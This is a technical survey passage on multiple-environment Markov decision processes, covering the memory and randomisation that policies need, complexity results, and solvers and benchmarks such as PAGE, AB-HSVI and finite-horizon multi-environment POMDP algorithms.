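None of the three approximation algorithms decides whether a policy can guarantee probability α in every environment. Running them with ever smaller ε eventually gives the answer if the universal value is above or below α. If the value equals α, the computed intervals contain α at every precision, so the procedure never stops.

Even if the universal value equals α, there may be no policy that guarantees probability α in every environment, only policies that come arbitrarily close. For α = 1, this is the difference between almost-sure and limit-sure winning, which have separate algorithms.

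The exact question is decidable if the model has no cycles apart from sinks. There are then only finitely many pure policies that differ before the run reaches a sink, and every policy is a mixture of them. A linear programme over the mixture weights finds the best guarantee, although the number of pure policies can be extremely large. With cycles, the 2014 equations decide the exact question for any given memory size, but a negative answer for one size does not rule out a policy with more memory, and some thresholds require infinite memory.

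## How much memory and randomness a policy needs

In a single MDP, some policy attains the best probability of satisfying a parity objective without randomising or remembering anything beyond the current state. With two environments, a policy may need to randomise or to remember more than the current state, and there may be no policy that attains the best probability. Raskin and Sankur give an example of each case, and all three examples have only a few states.

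As before, K is the number of possible memory contents, so a memoryless policy has K = 1. A policy with K = 1,024 needs ten bits of storage.

### A choice with nothing to observe

In the first example, the player makes a single choice. Action a reaches the target in e₁ and a losing sink in e₂, and action b does the reverse. Each pure policy loses in one of the environments, so its guaranteed probability of winning is 0. Choosing between a and b with a fair coin wins with probability 1/2 in both environments. Memory cannot replace randomization here, because the player has seen nothing before choosing. The card game with one draw from unequal decks shows that randomization can also help a player who has some evidence about the environment.

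### A count that no finite memory can hold

In the second example, the player collects evidence but has no control over when to stop. With the odds of the two-type duplicate-card game, it looks like this:

| State and action | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s, any action | s 0.6, t 0.3, u 0.1 | s 0.3, t 0.6, u 0.1 |
| t, any action | s | s |
| u, action b | win | lose |
| u, action c | lose | win |

Each direct return to s doubles the odds of e₁ against e₂, and each trip through t halves them. When the run reaches u, the best policy plays b if there have been more direct returns than trips through t, plays c if there have been fewer, and tosses a coin to choose between b and c if the counts are equal. This policy wins with probability 0.783 in both environments.

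No finite-memory policy does as well. Let P₁(w) and P₂(w) be the probabilities, in e₁ and e₂, of a history w that ends at u, which do not depend on the policy. Playing b after w adds P₁(w) to the success probability in e₁, while playing c adds P₂(w) to the one in e₂. The sum of the two success probabilities is therefore largest exactly when the policy always plays the action that succeeds in the environment where w is more likely.

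Suppose a pure policy with K memory contents did this. Consider the histories with K + 1 direct returns to s followed by k trips through t, for k = 0, 1, …, K. In all of them e₁ is ahead, so the policy must play b if the run now moves to u. There are K + 1 values of k but only K contents, so two values k₁ < k₂ lead to the same content. Every further k₂ − k₁ trips lead back to that content. The policy therefore still plays b after enough trips to put e₂ far ahead, when switching to c would improve the sum. If the memory updates are random, the same argument works with the set of contents that are possible after each history, because there are fewer than 2ᴷ such sets.

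Finite memory can still come close. The player can track how far one count is ahead of the other and stop the counter at fixed limits. With limits of −1 and 1, the policy has three memory contents and guarantees 0.683. With five contents it guarantees 0.750, and with nine it guarantees 0.780.

The coin is also necessary in this model. The run goes straight to u with probability 0.1, and all other ties together have probability 0.089. A pure policy has to give the whole 0.1 to one environment, and giving all the remaining ties to the other would not make up for it.

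### A best value that no policy attains

The third example removes the transition to u, so the player decides when to stop sampling. It has the same form as the duplicate-card game with unlimited draws. More memory allows more samples and a probability closer to 1, but even infinite memory does not give probability 1.

### Why certainty needs no coin

Randomisation is unnecessary when the required probability is 1. A randomised policy can make all its random choices before the run, which amounts to drawing a pure policy at random. If the randomised policy wins with probability 1 in an environment, then so does the drawn pure policy, except in draws of total probability 0. Because there are finitely many environments, the draws that fail in at least one of them also have total probability 0. Some pure policy therefore wins with probability 1 in every environment.

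A similar argument shows that pure policies suffice for limit-sure satisfaction. If a randomised policy fails with probability at most ε in each environment, its failure probabilities sum to at most |E|·ε. Some pure policy has a sum no larger than this, so it fails with probability at most |E|·ε in each environment. This bound tends to 0 as ε does. Neither argument extends to thresholds below 1, as the first example shows.

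The two arguments prove that suitable pure policies exist, but not that finite memory is enough to implement them. For example, if the delivery robot chooses its road by tossing a coin, a pure policy drawn in this way is a random infinite list of lefts and rights. Chatterjee and colleagues construct pure policies with finite memory for all parity objectives. Earlier, van der Vegt and colleagues proved that pure policies suffice for almost-sure reachability in models without cycles.

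### Memory for almost-sure satisfaction

The memory bound follows from the policy that tries each environment in turn. While the knowledge stays the same, the player has to remember whose policy they are playing and how many steps of the current turn have passed. That takes at most |Q| · |E| contents. Once the player settles on one policy, the step counter simply stays at its last value. The player needs a separate set of contents for each possible knowledge, so the total is at most

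|Q| · |E| · 2^|E|.

The memory a policy needs is polynomial for a fixed number of environments. In bits, it grows linearly with |E|, since the player can store what it knows as one yes-or-no entry per environment.

Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that some models require exponentially many memory contents. In their example, the environments come in n pairs, and each run first passes n forks. At the i-th fork, one environment of pair i always sends the run left and the other always sends it right, while all other environments send it each way with probability 1/2. Each fork therefore rules out one member of its pair. After the last fork, one candidate remains from each pair, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of candidates.

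The player then has n guesses to name the true environment, winning as soon as one is right and losing if all are wrong. A player who remembers every turn can name the n remaining candidates one after another and is sure to win.

With fewer than 2ⁿ memory states, two different sequences of turns can end in the same memory state. Together, these sequences leave at least n + 1 candidate environments, but the player has only n guesses, so the player loses with positive probability in at least one of them. Randomizing does not help, because every possible sequence of guesses still has length n. With 20 environments (n = 10), the player needs at least 1,024 memory states.

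The forks require so much memory because the run passes each of them only once. In the missing-card game, the player can draw again and can therefore afford to forget. Tracking every card seen takes about 2⁵² contents for the full deck, but the following policy also wins almost surely:

1. Suspect card 1, and wait for the other 51 cards to appear in a fixed order.
2. If the suspected card itself appears, suspect the next card and start the list again.
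3. If the list is complete, name the suspected card.

The missing card never appears, so the list for a wrong suspect is never completed, and the wrong suspect eventually turns up with probability 1. The player remembers one of 52 suspects and one of 52 positions in the list, which gives 2,704 possible memory states. But if the last card on the list of suspects is the missing one, this policy takes about 5,200 draws on average, compared with 230 for a player who remembers everything.

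### A coin in place of a counter

With two environments, random choices can replace the memory that a pure policy uses to switch between plans. Suppose a lock has two buttons, a and b, and resets after every second press. Between resets, pressing a twice opens it with probability 1/2 in e₁, and pressing b twice does so with the same probability in e₂. A pure memoryless policy always starts with the same button, so in one of the environments it never opens the lock.

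A pure policy with memory has to switch between a and b at the right pace. Pressing a, b, a, b, … never opens the lock in either environment. Pressing a, a, b, b, … opens it after six presses on average in e₁ and eight in e₂. A policy that tosses a coin to choose each press needs no memory, but it takes 16 presses on average in either environment.

For almost-sure reachability with two environments, Raskin and Sankur obtain a deterministic policy by alternating between the two environments' policies, following each for |Q| steps at a time. This policy needs up to 2·|Q| memory states, while the randomized version needs only one. Both counts assume that the model is in revealed form. In the original model, the player must also remember which environment a revealing transition has ruled out.

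For any number of environments, the randomised policies of Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges store only the knowledge. This takes at most 2^|E| memory states, so randomising removes the factor |Q| · |E| from the memory bound. The example with the forks shows that randomising cannot remove the exponential part.

### Memory for limit-sure satisfaction

A player who samples a distinguishing pair must also remember the results. The sampling bound calls for about N = 2·ln(1/ε)/η² samples, where η is the smallest positive difference between the probabilities of a transition in two environments. Chatterjee and colleagues combine a policy with m₁ contents for one group of environments and a policy with m₂ contents for the other into a policy with

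m₁ + m₂ + ⌈8·ln(1/ε)/η²⌉

contents. Their construction keeps two counters, one for the samples and one for how often the chosen next state occurred. However, a pair of counters that each go up to N has about N²/2 possible values, not a fixed multiple of N. Raskin and Sankur acknowledge the quadratic cost in their proof, although the summary of their results also gives a bound proportional to ln(1/ε)/η².

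A single running total needs only about N memory contents. Let m be the midpoint between the two probabilities of the next state q′, rounded to a multiple of about η/2. The player adds 1 − m whenever q′ occurs and subtracts m whenever it does not. The total tends to rise in one environment and fall in the other, and the player decides between them when it first reaches L or −L. By the method behind Hoeffding's inequality, the error probability is at most e^(−2ηL), so L = ln(1/ε)/(2η) keeps it to at most ε. Since the total moves in multiples of about η/2, it can take about 2·ln(1/ε)/η² values between −L and L.

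In the two-type duplicate-card game, the total is the lead of one type over the other. A player who stops at a lead of seven is wrong with probability 1/129. This player needs 13 memory contents while undecided and makes about 21 draws on average. A player who instead made 83 draws and kept two counters would need 3,570 memory contents.

Evidence from staying in a region also requires a counter. Raskin and Sankur count how often the player has taken an action that could have left the region in the other environment, instead of counting every step. If each such action leaves with probability at least p, then

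⌈ln ε / ln(1 − p)⌉

attempts are enough. For p = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, that is seven, however many steps lie between the attempts.

With many environments, the player also has to keep track of which ones are still possible. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that pure policies with exponential memory suffice for every ε. The example with the forks again gives a lower bound. Its only cycles are sinks, so the continuity argument for the quantified formulas applies here too, and policies with K memory contents can come arbitrarily close to probability 1 only if one of them attains it. For small enough ε, the player therefore still needs 2ⁿ memory contents.

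### Memory for thresholds below one

For thresholds, the first two examples rule out both pure policies and finite memory as a general solution. Finite memory does suffice if the policy may fall short by ε. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that some policy with at most

N = (2·|Q|)^(n·(|E|+1)) · |A| · ⌈8·ln²(8/ε)/η²⌉

contents comes within ε of any given policy in every environment. Here n is the number of steps for which the new policy copies the old one:

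n = ⌈2·p^(−2|Q|) · max(8·(|Q|·|A|)³/(ε·η²), ln(16/ε))⌉.

In these formulas, p is the smallest positive transition probability, and η must be below half the smallest positive difference between two environments. The first factor of N accounts for storing every possible history of n steps, once for each level of the recursion over environments.

For the model with s, t and u and ε = 0.01, this bound has more than two quintillion digits, but a counter with nine values is enough to achieve that precision.

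A general bound on memory can count transition tallies instead of whole histories. In the belief recursion of Bordais and Raskin, a near-optimal policy for a known prior depends on the current belief, which depends only on how often each transition has occurred, not on their order. If there are T transitions, the first m observations can produce at most (m + 1)ᵀ different tallies. Since m is at most exponential in the size of the input, the number of tallies is exponential, not doubly exponential. The bound stays exponential if the policy also records the tallies at which it dropped an environment, which happens at most |E| − 1 times. By the minimax argument for the least favourable prior, choosing at random among at most |E| such policies before the run is near-optimal in the worst case.

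### Fixing the amount of memory in advance

An engineer may want to know what a controller with a given memory can guarantee. Suppose the robot has to make one delivery. On the right road, it reaches the customer or turns back, each with probability 1/2. On the wrong road, it breaks down with probability 1/10 and otherwise turns back. A memoryless robot takes the left road with some fixed probability p. If x and y are its success probabilities in e₁, where left is right, and in e₂, then

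x = p·(1 + x)/2 + (1 − p)·9x/10,

y = (1 − p)·(1 + y)/2 + p·9y/10.

Both equations contain products of unknowns, such as p·x, so the system is quadratic. Its solution is x = 5p/(1 + 4p) and y = 5(1 − p)/(5 − 4p). The best guarantee is 5/6, at p = 1/2. With two memory contents, the robot can toss a coin for the first road and then alternate, which raises the guarantee to 19/22, or about 0.864.

A policy with K memory contents has up to |Q| · |A| · K² unknown probabilities, one for each combination of state, content, action and next content. There are also |E| · |Q| · K unknown success probabilities. The PSPACE bound for solving the equations in these unknowns assumes that K is written in unary, because if K is written in binary, the system of equations can be exponentially larger than the input.

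Chatterjee and colleagues extend the method to parity objectives by first enumerating every choice of which combinations have positive probability. Each choice fixes the graph of the combined model, and therefore the parts that a run cannot leave and in which it satisfies the objective. They then solve the reachability equations for these parts, requiring the chosen probabilities to be positive.

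The threshold problem stays hard when memory is limited, since the reduction from Product-Partition also covers K = 1. For almost-sure reachability, van der Vegt and colleagues prove that allowing only memoryless policies lowers the complexity from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete. An algorithm can guess which actions the policy uses in each state and then check every environment separately. They prove hardness by restricting their translation of quantified formulas to formulas with only ∃ variables. A memoryless policy can represent any truth assignment because the run visits each variable at most once.

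### Requirements by grade

| Grade | Randomisation | Memory contents |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in a single MDP, any threshold | not needed | 1 |
| Almost-sure | not needed, but can save memory | at most \|Q\| · \|E\| · 2^\|E\| if pure, 2^\|E\| if randomised; some models need 2^(\|E\|/2) |
| Limit-sure, error ε | not needed | exponential; sampling one pair takes about 2·ln(1/ε)/η²; some models need 2^(\|E\|/2) for small ε |
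| Threshold, within ε | needed in general | finite; doubly exponential by copying histories, exponential by tracking beliefs |
| Threshold, exactly | needed in general | infinite in some models |

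## Solvers, benchmarks and applications

Almost-sure reachability is the only temporal-logic problem described so far that has a dedicated solver. Most other software for hidden environments maximises a reward, either over a fixed number of steps or with later rewards discounted.

### Almost-sure reachability

Van der Vegt and colleagues built their solver, PAGE, on Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems. PAGE decides whether a single policy reaches the target with probability 1 in every environment. They compared it with a method that builds a belief MDP, the usual approach for POMDPs, and one that passes the search to a SAT solver, which looks for values that make a Boolean formula true.

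Exact probabilities don't matter for this problem, so a belief only has to record the visible state and the knowledge. That still allows up to |Q| · (2^|E| − 1) combinations, or about 105 million for 100 states and 20 environments. How many of them occur depends on the model. In the password example, a player who tries the 10,000 codes in a fixed order meets at most 10,000 different sets of candidates. In the missing-card game, chance decides which cards come up, and every non-empty set of candidates can occur. A specialised search gains little if the full belief MDP is small, and the belief method was faster than PAGE on Catchman, one of the benchmark families.

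*Solving Robust Reachability Using Quantified Boolean Formulas* (De Boer, 2023) instead translates the MEMDP into a quantified Boolean formula, so that general-purpose solvers for such formulas can do the search. The hardness proof translates in the opposite direction, from formulas to MEMDPs.

A reachability solver can handle some LTL objectives beyond plain reachability. If the robot has to make one delivery and avoid collisions until then, the product with the automaton already has a reachability objective. For the repeated task G¬b ∧ GF a, the product has a Büchi objective, which *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in MEMDPs* converts into a reachability objective. PAGE could therefore decide this formula too, and any other whose deterministic automaton has a Büchi condition. This approach does not work for FG a, which no deterministic Büchi automaton can express.

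### What exists only as a proof

The algorithms for general parity and Rabin objectives, for limit-sure winning and for the gap problem exist as proofs and pseudo-code. Raskin describes them all in his 2026 survey but mentions no implementation of any.

The almost-sure parity algorithm of 2025 should be easier to implement than the limit-sure algorithm. It mostly calls routines that solve ordinary MDPs, so the programming should be modest for a handful of environments. The limit-sure algorithm makes more recursive calls and also compares probabilities, which requires either exact fractions or a rule for when two estimates count as equal.

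Searching over finite-memory policies for the gap problem is impractical as written because the memory bound is enormous even for tiny models. The belief recursion of Bordais and Raskin looks more promising if a program stores its results, though their space bound does not allow for this storage. In the card game with forced guesses, at the precision used earlier, only 13 beliefs occur before the algorithm drops a deck, and the counter starts at about 20,600. A table of results would therefore need at most about 268,000 entries, one for each pair of belief and counter value. Without the table, the recursion branches in two at every draw. Nobody has measured how many beliefs occur in larger models.

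*Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) presents algorithms for reachability and parity on robust MDPs, where an adversary may change the probabilities during the run, and tests a prototype on benchmarks from the literature. Such a tool can show that an MEMDP has a winning policy if the uncertainty sets contain every environment's distributions, because a policy that wins with probability 1 against this stronger adversary also does so in each fixed environment. If the robust MDP has no such policy, the MEMDP may still have one, since the player may be able to win by learning which environment it is in.

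*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) addresses a related problem in which the environments are unknown. Its software, built on the model checker PRISM, learns from data and produces policies with a guarantee across environments, whereas an MEMDP solver starts from a complete list of transition functions.

### Discounted reward under a prior

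Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2020) report the best-known experiments with MEMDPs in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes: Efficient Analysis and Applications*. Unlike in the rest of the theory, the goal is to maximise the expected discounted reward when the environment comes from a known prior, so a policy may do badly in an unlikely environment. There is no temporal-logic objective.

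Their solvers exploit the fact that only the environment is hidden. In a general POMDP with n states, a belief update has to consider every pair of an old and a new state, which takes time proportional to n². In an MEMDP, the player sees both states, so the update needs only one multiplication per environment, followed by a division to make the weights sum to 1. With 1,000 visible states and eight environments, the translated POMDP has 8,000 states and 64 million pairs, whereas the MEMDP update needs eight multiplications. (A POMDP solver that skips impossible states does much better than 64 million, but it still has to look for the successors.)

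The main application is a shop that recommends products. Each environment is a type of customer, and the shop learns a customer's type from their choices. In a synthetic test with eight types, eight products and sequences of length five, Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues obtained these results:

| Method | Accuracy of recommendations | Accuracy in identifying the type | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
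| Single averaged MDP | 0.12 ± 0.03 | – | 5 h 30 min |
| Point-based POMDP solver | – | – | ran out of memory |
| POMCP | 0.64 ± 0.27 | 0.79 ± 0.33 | 9 min 36 s |
| POMCP, exact beliefs | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 14 s |
| PAMCP | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.85 ± 0.30 | 14 s |
| PAMCP, exact beliefs | 0.75 ± 0.08 | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 36 s |

The averaged MDP mixes the transition probabilities of all customer types, so it doesn't describe any actual customer. Its accuracy is about the same as picking one of eight products at random. POMCP plans by simulating possible futures and represents its belief with a random sample of environments. PAMCP is a variant that starts each search from information about the past.

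Exact beliefs make both POMCP and PAMCP more accurate and their results much less erratic, probably because a small sample can lose the true environment by chance and never recover it. Exact beliefs also made POMCP about 40 times faster here, but they made PAMCP slower.

The other experiments concern uncertain parameters. If a model has three unknown probabilities and each can take five values, each combination is an environment, so there are 125 environments. One such test is the parametric Hallway problem, in which a robot has to find its way through a maze. Raskin gives the layout of the maze and the chance that an action fails as examples of what the robot may not know.

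Operations researchers study the same structure under the name multi-model MDPs, often for medical decisions. According to Raskin, they typically maximise a weighted average over the models, using integer programming for finite horizons and branch-and-bound search for infinite ones.

Suilen (2020), in *Entropy Guided Decision Making in Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, chooses actions by how much entropy they are expected to remove from the belief, in order to favour actions that help identify the environment. In the duplicate-card game with the prior (1/4, 3/4), a draw removes about 0.06 bits on average. A guess removes all 0.81 bits, because winning or losing reveals the deck, but it also ends the game, so the information comes too late to use. A player who only maximised the expected loss of entropy would guess at once and have no preference about which card to name. Any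 method based on entropy therefore also has to take the objective into account.

### Hidden states as well as hidden environments

A robot with a poor position sensor may be unable to determine its environment or its exact state. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, model this with a finite set of POMDPs that share their states, actions and observations but may differ in all their probabilities and rewards. They seek the policy that maximizes expected reward in the worst environment, over a finite or discounted infinite horizon.

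The method uses a linear programme to find the least favourable prior, under which the best available policy earns least. It represents each pure policy by a list of expected rewards, one for each possible starting state, where the environment is part of the state. The dual programme has the same optimal value and gives the probabilities with which the player should mix the policies.

In the card game with unequal decks, the first programme returns the least favourable prior calculated earlier, and the dual returns the optimal mixture of "always guess 1" and "guess the card drawn".

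Listing all pure policies is rarely feasible, so Bovy and colleagues adapt a POMDP algorithm, heuristic search value iteration, and call the result AB-HSVI. It maintains a lower and an upper bound on the prior value. After each search, it finds the prior where the lower bound is smallest and starts the next search there. It stops when the two bounds at that prior differ by less than ε. This is enough for the worst case because the universal value lies between those two bounds.

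AB-HSVI ran with a discount factor of 0.95 and a limit of one hour. In the Bird problem, experts disagree about how to protect an endangered species. On the full model, AB-HSVI converged in time for only one of seven problem sizes, taking 2,039 seconds with three states, three actions and three experts. It converged on two of the seven when the experts disagreed about transitions but not observations, and on five when they disagreed about observations but not transitions. No version with four or five states converged.

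These instances are deliberately hard. Bovy and colleagues also generated 100 random models with three states, three actions and three experts that agreed on observations, and could solve 65 of them in under 30 seconds each.

The RockSample benchmark, in which a robot on a grid has to find the good rocks, allows larger models. AB-HSVI solved a 7 × 7 grid with 99 states and two environments in 1,281 seconds when the rocks were near the start. On a 4 × 4 grid with two environments, placing the rocks far from the start instead of nearby increased the time from 131 to 1,589 seconds.

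The number of environments also affects running time. On a 3 × 3 grid, finding the robust policy took 2.1 times as long as solving all the individual POMDPs for two environments, 17.7 times for three and 65.1 times for four. The robust policy did far better in the worst case than a policy optimised for the wrong environment.

### Short horizons

Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, consider only the total reward over a fixed number of steps k. They prove that deciding whether a policy can guarantee a given reward is PSPACE-complete if k is written in unary. A single POMDP has the same complexity, even though the player may now need to randomise when there are multiple environments. With n environments, a mixture of at most n pure policies is enough. An algorithm can construct these policies one action at a time and keep only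 their rewards, so it never has to store a whole policy.

Their practical algorithm gives up the guarantee of polynomial memory. It keeps a separate belief about the state for each environment and, working backwards from the last step, computes which combinations of rewards pure policies can earn from those beliefs. At each step, it discards every combination that another matches or beats in all environments. In the game with unequal decks, it would discard "guess the other card", with rewards (2/5, 1/4), because "guess the card drawn" earns more in both environments.

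The following table compares its running times with those of Bovy and colleagues' tool, set to allow no approximation error. Brice and colleagues report that allowing some error did not significantly change the tool's speed. The states are those reachable within the horizon.

| Benchmark | States | Environments | Steps | Bovy and colleagues | Brice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 3 × 3, one good rock of two | 26 | 2 | 4 | 1.7 s | 0.23 s |
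| RockSample, 6 × 6, one good rock of two | 35 | 2 | 6 | 43 s | 19 s |
| RockSample, 3 × 3, four good rocks of seven | 574 | 35 | 5 | over 1 h | 784 s |
| Robot navigation, CIT map | 48 | 2 | 2 | 304 s | 0.02 s |
| Robot navigation, CIT map | 48 | 2 | 6 | over 1 h | 914 s |
| Friend-or-foe identification | 15 | 3 | 6 | over 1 h | 271 s |

The new algorithm scales well with the number of environments but poorly with the length of the horizon. On the navigation map, extending the horizon by four steps multiplies its running time by about 41,000. The longest horizon it solved in any test was seven steps.

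Brice and colleagues suggest also using the algorithm for discounted rewards, by ignoring everything after step k. With the discount factor of 0.95 from the AB-HSVI experiments, however, the rewards after the first seven steps account for 70 per cent of the total weight. Reducing this share to 1 per cent would take 90 steps.

Maris Galesloot and others (2025) restrict the policy to a finite-state controller and improve it in small steps, each time adjusting it for the environment where it currently performs worst. Brice and colleagues describe this as a complementary method that scales better but does not compute the exact value over all policies.

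None of these tools for hidden states handles parity or LTL objectives over infinite runs. They can handle reachability with a deadline if the only reward is 1 for the first visit to the target, because the expected total reward is then the probability of reaching the target within k steps. As k grows, the best worst-case value rises towards the universal value for reachability, but the computation does not show how close it is. In the two-type duplicate-card game, seven steps are enough for three draws and a guess, which wins with probability 20/27, or about 0.74. Guaranteeing a win probability of 0.99 takes 47 draws, or 95 steps.
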